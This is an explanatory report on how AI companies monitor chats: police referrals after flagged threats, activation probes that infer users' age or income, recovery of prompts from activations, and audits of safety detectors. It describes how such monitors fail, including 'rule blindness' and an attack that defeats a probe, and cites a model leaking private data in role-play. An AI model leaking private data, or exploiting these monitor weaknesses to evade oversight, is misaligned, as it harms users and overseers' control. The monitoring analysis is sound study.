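Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after private tests with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. It works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google. In Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's version, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and Help Net Security reports that all the data stays in that provider's environment. The system did not yet support Microsoft's Foundry service. On 9 November, Anthropic had extended the rule behind the system to two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

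OpenAI had said it would start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and publish a technical white paper the same month. By late November, its documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers, with instructions for setting up their storage. The documentation also refers to an appendix of the white paper, so the paper exists, but doesn't say when it was published.

The second version of the system, in which OpenAI stores the content, is now called "Private Retention". OpenAI says it encrypts this content and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. It may keep flagged content and a sample of unflagged requests for automated review. In August OpenAI promised that the customer would control the encryption keys, but the documentation's description of Private Retention does not specify who holds them.

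Both companies describe these systems as software that examines prompts and responses, and neither mentions activations. The software could recompute activations from the stored text, but nothing in the announcements indicates that it does. The monitoring across requests more likely reads only text.

Probes that score a request while the model is answering don't need stored conversations, so they can run under zero data retention, but their scores might still be kept. OpenAI says that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain "classifier outputs" and that approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs. It doesn't say that the classifier outputs are excluded too. If they remain, and if some come from activation classifiers, OpenAI could have a record that a conversation resembled a request for a weapon even after deleting its text.

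Some internal states can also survive under zero data retention, which covers the customer's content but not everything the model computes from it. OpenAI says it may store key/value tensors, which are numbers the model computes from its activations at each layer, to avoid processing the same prompt twice. It encrypts them, keeps them on the machines that run the model and deletes them within 24 hours. It doesn't mention using them for monitoring.

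People with ordinary subscriptions get none of these protections. Axios reports that OpenAI designed its system for eligible businesses and left the data settings for its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Anthropic's consumer plans also keep their existing rules. A bank can now insist that only its own staff read a flagged conversation, but consumers cannot choose who reads theirs, even when they have asked about a debt or an illness.

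## From a flagged conversation to a human reader and the police

In August 2025 OpenAI told ordinary ChatGPT users when its staff might read their conversations. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that the disclosure was in the middle of a long blog post about mental health. When OpenAI detects someone planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases.

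An automated flag on a consumer's conversation can therefore lead to human review, a ban and a police referral. Many users were furious. Some pointed out that armed officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis deadly. Others expected governments to press for wider reporting, and a public defender worried about lawyers who use chatbots to write about their clients' crimes. A month earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that conversations with chatbots should be confidential, like those with a therapist or lawyer.

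Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer, called the policy the predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users do. Pressure on OpenAI to report users has since grown because of a decision it made two months before the blog post.

### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a former pupil of the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

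On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then went to the school, where she killed five children and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI said after the attack that it had considered a referral and decided the account's activity did not meet its threshold. The lawsuits allege that the reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. British Columbia's claim that Altman was among those leaders relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Other plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible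 for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders allegedly required a threat to be "credible and imminent", meaning that the person might really carry it out and was about to do so. The attack came about eight months after the flag, so OpenAI may have been right that it was not imminent. But this test will miss someone who plans for months, and a company that sees only the chats can't easily tell how far the plan has got.

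Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited, found no grounds for an arrest and left. They might also have looked for guns or talked to her family, which OpenAI couldn't do.

The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. British Columbia points out that OpenAI held her name, email address, IP addresses and approximate location for both accounts. OpenAI has said that it did not report her partly out of respect for her privacy. The province replies that the privacy policy then in force for users outside the United States and the EU allowed disclosure to protect the public. The policy did not require such disclosure, however.

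### The lawsuits and the new promises

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school district sued in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, on eight counts including negligence. They accuse OpenAI of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and want it to help pay for the emergency response and a new school. By then there were 37 other lawsuits in the United States over the attack, and OpenAI had not responded to the province's complaint.

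The complaint also criticises ChatGPT's design, objecting that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, tells ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" when a user's purpose is unclear. It alleges that ChatGPT itself reinforced the attacker's violent ideas, a claim that doesn't depend on who should have called the police.

The province still hasn't seen the conversations. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the reviewers or the leaders assessed the danger correctly.

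OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats after the Canadian government demanded changes in February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. This lowers the threshold considerably if threats no longer also have to be imminent. OpenAI also says it has improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban. In April, Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

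On the day British Columbia sued OpenAI, Sharma was still calling for "strong national safeguards" for AI, according to Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*. So the changes that followed the shooting were mainly OpenAI's own commitments, which it could revise. The province wants a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

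### The Florida woman who used Claude as a diary

Five days after British Columbia sued OpenAI for reporting too little, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun, according to the message times in Vesti.bg's *Жена мислела, че разговорите ѝ с AI чатбот са лични* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* quotes the words "last chance" from the second message.

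Anthropic's system flagged the conversation and passed it to human reviewers, who reported it to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home on 30 September without incident. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said that she later described using AI like a "diary", and he warned users that "you are never truly anonymous" (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She reportedly denied intending an attack (RMF24, *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*).

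Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, a felony. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. News reports in early December mentioned the charge but no plea or verdict.

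Anthropic had good grounds for the referral because the messages named a target and a weapon, and a reviewer who reads "last chance" has no safe way to find out whether the writer means it. But a felony charge is much harsher than a visit to check on her, and Anthropic could not control which would follow.

The charge also raises a legal problem, because the safety review may itself help to make the message a crime. Florida's law covers threats that someone sends "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). A paper diary in a locked drawer would probably not meet that description, but a chat with Claude may, because Anthropic's reviewers can read it. The same words might be legal on a service where no human could read them.

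Another case did not test that argument because the defendant pleaded guilty. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. In August he pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats under the same law, and he received eight years' probation.

McArthur found that police in Lee County had used this law to arrest at least two dozen children between the start of 2020 and late 2022. A reviewer who refers a conversation to the police is unlikely to know how readily the local force makes arrests, although that may affect the user more than Anthropic's own decisions.

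### A joke, an FBI alert and a search for explosives

On 24 November, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, grew angry at Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*). On 2 December, officers searched his apartment for explosives and found none, while a tactical unit stood by.

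The man said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke, and the police concluded that he posed no danger. Moon reports that the police were still considering whether he could face charges, but The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police told the news agency AFP the case was closed.

Anthropic reportedly alerted the FBI immediately, but the officers arrived eight days after the threat. That is slow if anyone believed a bomb was on its way. If nobody believed it, a police visit was a frightening way to respond to a joke.

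Anthropic was both the target and the company that decided whether to report the man. The same was true in August, when a San Francisco user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and told the police four days after the message, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). Any company would report such a threat, but reviewers may find it hard to judge calmly when somebody threatens their colleagues, so a second opinion from outside would be useful.

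| Case | What the user wrote about | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Gun violence, to ChatGPT | OpenAI banned the account but made no report; the user killed eight people in February 2026 |
| Florida, March 2026 | Killing a former girlfriend, to ChatGPT | OpenAI told the FBI; guilty plea and probation |
| San Antonio, August 2026 | Shooting at a nearby elementary school, to an Anthropic chatbot | The FBI alerted the police; arrest on a felony charge |
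| San Francisco, August 2026 | Having Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights", to Claude | Anthropic told the police; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Lee County, September 2026 | Attacking a sheriff's office, to Claude | Anthropic told law enforcement; arrest on a felony charge |
| Namyangju, November 2026 | Bombing Anthropic's headquarters, to Claude | Anthropic told the FBI; police searched the home and found nothing |

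These cases can't show how often referrals are mistaken. They became public because of an attack, a court case, a police search or a leaked report, and a referral that the police dropped would rarely make the news.

### If the flag had come from activations

None of the reports on these cases shows that a probe produced the flag. In Florida, investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits refer to an "automated system". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) points out that reports on the Korean case don't explain how Anthropic noticed the messages.

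OpenAI probably did not flag Van Rootselaar's account by monitoring its model's activations. The misuse probes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described check for weapons and hacking dangers rather than threats by individuals, and OpenAI began using its own probes long after it flagged the account.

A probe for violent intent would change the reviewer's job because it could flag conversations that contain no threats. Suppose a user spends three weeks asking about hunting rifles, school holidays and how long ambulances take to reach rural areas. He never threatens anyone, but the probe scores the conversation 0.93 for "intends violence". He might be planning an attack, or he might be a father who hunts and has just moved to the countryside.

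When a monitor flags the sentence "I'm going to shoot up the sheriff's office", a reviewer can read it and disagree with the monitor. A reviewer given a score of 0.93 has no such sentence to assess, and highlighted words such as "rifle" and "school" would help little. A cautious reviewer might refer the case because ignoring a high score would look terrible if an attack followed.

The police would have the same problem. An officer who wants a search warrant needs facts that a judge can assess, and a score means little without the probe's error rates on similar conversations. The user would also find it harder to defend himself, because he couldn't explain a score of 0.93 the way the Korean man could explain what he had meant by his sentence.

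A probe might still do better than a list of phrases. If Claude's activations differ between a furious joke and a serious plan, a probe could have spared the Korean man a search. But the probe would measure the model's representation of him, which could be wrong. A sensible rule would use a probe to select which conversations a reviewer sees, but require the reviewer to base any referral on the user's own words. Under this rule, some careful attackers would escape referral because they never write anything explicit.

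### The therapist's duty to warn

The main precedent for a duty to report comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

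In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. The duty applies when a therapist concludes that a patient is dangerous, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then take reasonable steps, such as warning the victim or calling the police.

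If the lawsuits are right, the Tumbler Ridge case is very similar, because trained reviewers concluded that someone was dangerous and nobody warned the people she went on to kill. OpenAI's staff had already read her conversations, so keeping them from the police protected only part of her privacy, while the children at the school bore the risk.

The law generally doesn't protect conversations between alleged accomplices as it protects those between lawyers and clients. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor quoted in The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, suggests that courts could apply similar principles to chatbot conversations. He also thinks developers could help prevent violence by notifying the police.

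But a therapist has met the patient, can ask another question and may be able to arrange treatment, while a reviewer at an AI company sees a transcript written by a stranger. Telling the police may also not be enough, since Tarasoff was killed even though the psychologist had told them.

California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A similar rule for chatbots would probably cover the Korean man's joke, since he named his target, but it might not cover Van Rootselaar's conversations if she described scenarios without naming anyone. Lawmakers who want companies to report cases like hers would need a broader rule, which would also cover more people who are writing thrillers or venting.

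### When a wrongful visit is worth the risk

Some false alarms are worth accepting if the police can prevent a massacre. Let p be the chance that the user will attack, q the chance that a report prevents the attack, H the harm the attack would do, and C the harm of reporting a harmless person. Reporting does more good than harm when:

p · q · H > (1 − p) · C, which means p > C / (q · H + C)

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful police visit, and reporting an attacker prevents the attack one time in ten. With C = 1 and H = 10,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A company would then be right to report people who are almost certainly harmless, and at the threshold the police would visit 1,000 harmless people for each real attacker.

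If the total harm from a wrongful report is 50 times higher, because visits go badly and other users become afraid to talk, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. So people who agree about how terrible a school shooting is can still disagree about when to call the police. The threshold depends heavily on q and C, and nobody has good estimates of either for chatbots.

Several things suggest that C is large. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 while he was in a psychotic crisis involving AI. She also raises the danger of swatting, in which someone fakes an emergency to send armed police to another person's home. A swatter could open an account in a victim's name and type threats into it. An IP address may lead police to the household a message came from without showing who wrote it.

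The chilling effect could also keep people from seeking help. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may tell nobody if he expects the chatbot's owner to call the police.

Some evidence for this comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their intentions, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of states can't exclude other causes, and the result may not apply to chatbots, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

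Lawsuits could also push companies towards reporting too much. OpenAI faces dozens of suits over an attack it did not report, while a mistaken report mainly burdens the user and the police. A company concerned only with its own liability would treat C as close to zero. Diab himself warns that reporting every suspicious message could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. This would be likely because real cases are rare, as with the weapons monitor. Matthew Trail, a legal scholar at Goethe University in Germany, opposes using chatbots to predict crimes and questions whether companies should collect more personal data to improve such predictions.

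A duty that depended only on what reviewers knew would instead encourage a company to reduce its liability by hiring fewer reviewers or telling them to read less. Courts could avoid this by also asking whether the company had taken reasonable care to look, but that would amount to requiring surveillance of everyone.

The best compromise is probably a narrow duty to report when a trained reviewer finds a serious threat or specific planning in the user's own words, even if the attack is not imminent. Where possible, the company would report to a crisis team that includes mental health workers, so that a person in distress doesn't meet armed officers first. This would still produce some wrongful visits, but fewer than a duty to report every flag.

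### What users find out, and when

Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement. The report doesn't count cases that Anthropic refers on its own initiative, so its method would have left out the three cases in San Francisco, Florida and Korea, where Anthropic approached the authorities itself. A more useful report would give the number of conversations that employees read, the number they referred and how those referrals ended.

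Anthropic's policies also set different thresholds for disclosure. Since 10 September 2026 its privacy policy has allowed disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". Its policy on government requests makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. The privacy policy covers property and doesn't mention imminence, so someone who read only the policy on government requests would underestimate what Anthropic allows itself to disclose. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained which criteria it applied in Korea, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

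When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic generally notifies the user, with exceptions for legal restrictions and emergencies. That promise does little for users whom Anthropic reports without being asked. Telling a would-be attacker in advance would be reckless, but once the police have closed a case, Anthropic could tell a user who proved harmless what it had disclosed.

Users can appeal a ban by OpenAI or Anthropic, but a successful appeal only restores the account and can't undo a search or an arrest. The company may also keep a record of the user. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has said it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". A user the company wrongly reported would have good reason to want that record corrected.

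In a DuckDuckGo survey of 2,000 American adults, only 25% knew that the government could subpoena their AI chats, Vesti.bg reports. This lack of knowledge is more serious because about a third of the AI users surveyed had told a chatbot things they had kept from people they trusted. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such results.

### Reading chats to improve the product

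Companies also have people read conversations to find out how well their products work. Contractors who reviewed Microsoft Copilot's image editor could see users' prompts, uploaded photographs and the edited results, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Some of the material was sexual, disturbing or possibly illegal, but the contractors' job was to judge whether the AI had done what the user asked. In September 2026, 404 Media's reporting on "Project Lily" brought similar scrutiny to OpenAI's use of contractors.

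Safety reviewers mostly read conversations that a monitor has flagged, and their decisions can lead to a ban or an arrest. Product reviewers may read any conversation in their sample, but only to grade the software. Most users will never write anything that looks like a threat, so product review is more likely to intrude on their privacy. They can usually opt out of it, at least in part, by turning off the setting that lets a company use their chats for training, but they can't opt out of safety review.

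The two kinds of review can overlap when a contractor grading an answer finds a threat. If the company tells contractors to report such cases, product review becomes a second safety monitor, covering conversations that no detector flagged. If it doesn't, a contractor may read a plan for an attack and rate the chatbot's reply without reporting the plan.

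## What internal states reveal about users, and how a probe can be given a new target

A probe can reveal more about a user than an employee would learn by reading the conversation. It can estimate things the user never mentioned, such as age or income, because people from different backgrounds write differently and the model's activations reflect those differences.

### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses

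Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Real conversations with labelled users were hard to find, so the researchers used two language models to generate roughly 13,900 conversations in which the user played a part, such as a teenager or a wealthy person. On conversations held back from training, the best probe for each trait was 94 to 98% accurate.

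The researchers could also use probes to change the chatbot's behaviour by pushing its activations in the direction that a probe had learned. At first the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and for part of the session a dashboard beside the chat showed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have done better, with at least 82% right, because all the participants had college degrees and 17 of them were between 18 and 34. The readings were also less accurate for women than for men (58.6% against 70.4%, averaged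 over all turns).

Seven participants worried about their privacy, and some of them feared that advertisers would get the estimates. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot inferred about them. Most still wanted the dashboard, and one explained that if the model was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it". She also found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male. The dashboard let her see and correct the chatbot's estimates of her, which she could not do if they went to an advertiser instead.

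It is less clear that the chatbot really forms a picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until it is compared with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the same thing, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

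If word choice alone predicted a trait with 92% accuracy and a probe reached 96%, the probe would close half of the gap to perfect prediction. Garg compared four influential probing studies, including one about users' demographics, with a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. High accuracy alone therefore can't establish that a model represents its user. The Hawaii example is better evidence, because the answer changed when the activations did.

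The distinction matters scientifically but offers users little reassurance. If someone's wording reveals their age, anyone with the text can estimate it using an ordinary classifier, without access to the model.

### Getting the text back

Activations can reveal much more than four traits. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, claim that they contain the user's exact words. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs:

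s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

Here s and s′ are two prompts, and r(s) stands for the activations at the last token of s. The squared distance between r(s) and r(s′) is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. The researchers construct one set of weights for which r(s) and r(s′) differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore miss the thin set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move them onto it.

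The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in real models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activations. Storing the weights at much lower precision produced no collisions either.

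They also reconstructed prompts from activations, one token at a time. This is possible because a language model reads from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. With GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, they recovered all 100 prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. With compressed versions of two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they recovered 10-token prompts without error, in about two minutes for the smaller model and nine for the larger.

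The method needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in the text. The developer of a closed model would have the weights, but someone who stole its activations would not. The last token's activations should in principle identify the whole prompt, but the researchers leave finding an efficient way to recover it to future work. Adding random noise protects the text only if the noise is large enough, because their guarantee still holds when the noise is smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two most similar candidate tokens.

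Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method on GPT-2 and recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most errors were in common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly. In a question about the symptoms of thallium poisoning, it would be more likely to get "of" wrong than "thallium". They conclude that these activations are as sensitive as the original text, which is fair for GPT-2 and short prompts.

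Nobody can reconstruct a conversation from a probe's score. A score stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, so a huge number of conversations share each one.

### Recomputing what somebody deleted

Companies have little reason to store full activations. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-token message in Llama-3.3-70B take up about 1.3 gigabytes, while the text takes up a few kilobytes. A company that keeps the text and the weights can recompute the activations at any time, with only small rounding differences.

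A developer could train a probe in 2028 and run it on saved conversations from 2026. This would take more compute than live monitoring, because the model would have to process every conversation again, but the developer could then run any number of probes on the resulting activations.

Some internal states stay in storage for a while, such as the key/value tensors that OpenAI may keep in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked cache of such tensors as one way an attacker might obtain internal states.

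### Scores and activations under the GDPR

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice reads this broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script, and the court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions count as personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. A score of 0.93 for "seeks weapons help", stored with someone's account, is an assessment of this kind even if it is wrong.

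The legal status of activations is less settled. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning doesn't cover activations, which preserve the user's exact words, and that anyone who stores activations should have the same duties as someone who stores the prompts. As computer scientists, they have no legal authority, but their argument is convincing where the company also holds the weights.

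The case for treating activations as personal data is weaker when the recipient doesn't have the model's weights. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that data stripped of names can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify people. A contractor who received a closed model's activations without weights or account details might therefore hold no personal data, although the developer would.

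The GDPR also applies to a probe that stores nothing, because it covers any operation on personal data, including reading the data once and discarding it. The company still needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse.

The rules are stricter for special-category data, which includes information about health, religion, sexual orientation, trade union membership and political opinions. A company needs one of a short list of justifications to process it, such as explicit consent. None of the four traits that Chen and colleagues inferred falls into this category, but a probe for depression or party allegiance would produce data that does.

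Information can count as special-category data even if it only implies a sensitive trait. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the court decided that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing such data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. A year later, in a case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The protection therefore also applies when a probe wrongly labels a user as gay.

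On this reading, a chat about antidepressants contains health data even without a probe, so chatbot companies handle special-category data all the time. A probe still makes the user's position worse, because it turns a passing remark in a long conversation into a label the company can use to sort its customers.

Producing a score can itself count as a decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a score that a lender relied on heavily. If an operator closed accounts because of scores from a developer's probe, the developer could have trouble arguing that it had only supplied a number.

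### The same arithmetic with different labels

The legal duties depend on what a probe detects, which is hard to establish from outside the company. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, trained probes to block requests that would violate somebody's privacy. These probes use the same formula as Chen and colleagues' probes for age and income. A probe for weapons requests and a probe for political dissent could also share this formula, and have the same size and speed. Their weights would differ because different training examples had been labelled "yes".

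Das and Fioretto's probe for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 7 kilobytes. An inspector who opened the file would find about 3,600 numbers and no indication of their purpose. A text monitor is easier to inspect because its instructions are usually in plain language, so anyone who read them would notice a request to look for supporters of the opposition.

Users can learn even less, since a probe that only adds a mark to an account produces no visible sign.

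A probe can also detect the wrong thing by accident. Chen and colleagues first included "non-binary" among their gender categories, then removed it because the artificial conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. Had they kept it, a probe labelled as detecting gender would partly have detected sexual orientation, which is special-category data. So even when a company is honest, a probe's label doesn't fully establish what it detects.

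### What compliance detectors respond to

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the output of detectors meant to enforce a written rule depends on that rule. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A detector flags this violation, but it also flags the case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. They call this rule blindness.

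The researchers tested deployed text-based detectors and their own probe, which needs only ten pairs of compliant and non-compliant examples. The probe compares the average activations of the two groups and scores a new case by how far its activations lie towards one group or the other. They rebuilt the probe for each version of the test, mostly using a model with 1 billion parameters, and measured AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

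| What the probe received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| The case with no rule | 0.955 |
| The case with a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| The rule with no case | 0.563 |

The probe did just as well without the rule. A detector trained to tell positive from negative film reviews averaged 0.914. Much of what looked like knowledge of regulation may therefore have been a representation of the story going badly.

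A sceptic could object that the cases were too easy, since a company that hides records sounds guilty under almost any rule. The researchers therefore built 200 sets of four cases in which neither the rule nor the story gives away the answer. A set about data retention might look like this:

| | Data kept for 60 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete within 90 days" | Complies | Violates |
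| "Keep for at least 90 days" | Violates | Complies |

Guessing would get all four right in 6.25% of sets (0.5⁴). The ready-made detectors had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe trained directly on these cases reached 0.67 and got all four right in 11% of sets. A language model did no better than chance when it had to answer in a single token, but it solved about 74% of a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step.

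One of the detectors was designed to follow rules that the customer supplies. In a separate test, it cited the right clause more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the detector changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, so citing the right clause did not show that it had applied it.

Sadhu and colleagues didn't test the misuse probes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run, which have a fixed target and so don't need to interpret a new rule each time. But these companies use written policies to tell users what the probes look for, and the audit gives good reason to doubt that the probes follow those policies closely. A flag named "violates the weapons policy" may mean only that a conversation sounds like wrongdoing. If the company relaxed the policy, the probe might keep flagging what it now allows.

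A reviewer should therefore treat such a flag as a reason to look at the conversation, never as a finding that the user broke the rule. Applying the rule properly seems to require a person, or a model that reads the conversation and reasons about it. This is a problem for privacy, since the probe was attractive partly because it can't read and reason about conversations.

### Checking a probe from outside

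Outsiders can get some evidence of what a probe targets by sending the chatbot pairs of messages that differ in one respect, such as the political party they mention, and comparing the refusals. This fails if the probe's flags have no visible effect. A proper audit requires the company to let someone run test conversations and see the probe's scores.

Even then, a clean result has limits. If an auditor tries n harmless conversations about politics and the probe flags none, the true flagging rate f is, with 95% confidence, roughly

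f < 3/n

After 3,000 tests, the auditor could say that the probe flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations. On a service with 10 million such conversations, the probe could still flag up to 10,000. A probe aimed at one small protest group could easily pass if none of the test conversations mentioned the group. Auditors should therefore also see the labelled training examples, which show most directly what the company wanted to detect.

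The company could also replace the probe after the audit. To make this detectable, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Remote attestation, which gives outsiders evidence of what software a machine is running, could then confirm that the approved probe is in use.

A simpler measure is a public list of everything the company's probes look for. Anthropic and OpenAI already name broad areas such as biological weapons and hacking. If a company published a complete list and then secretly added political dissent to its probes' targets, it would be breaking a specific promise, and regulators or customers could hold it to account. The list would still need an audit, because publishing it would not prove that the company was keeping to it.

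The main objection to disclosure is that it helps people evade the monitor. This is a serious concern if weights and thresholds are disclosed. When Sadhu and colleagues attacked their own probe with full access to its workings, they eliminated the benefit of using it to choose between a model's answers. Broad categories are much less useful to an attacker, who can already guess that an AI company looks for nerve agents. A very detailed list could still do harm by revealing which dangerous substances the company had overlooked. It would be sensible for companies to publish the broad categories and error rates, and show the rest to auditors bound to secrecy.

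### A probe that protects privacy

Probes can also stop a model from revealing other people's private information. An AI agent that handles someone's insurance claims may need access to their medical records, and an insurer's representative might try to talk the agent into disclosing more than the claim requires.

Models seem to have some internal representation of what they should keep private. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, found that probes could separate appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly in artificial examples. But in 200 role-play scenarios, one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, revealed private information 42.5% of the time. Only 100 of the scenarios called for secrecy, so if all the leaks occurred in those, the model failed in 85 of them.

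NeuroFilter, which Das and Fioretto first released in January 2026, uses activations to refuse such requests before the agent answers. Its starting point is Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, reduced to a rule that a computer can apply:

ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if telling a person in role ρ about attribute a is appropriate, and 0 if it is not

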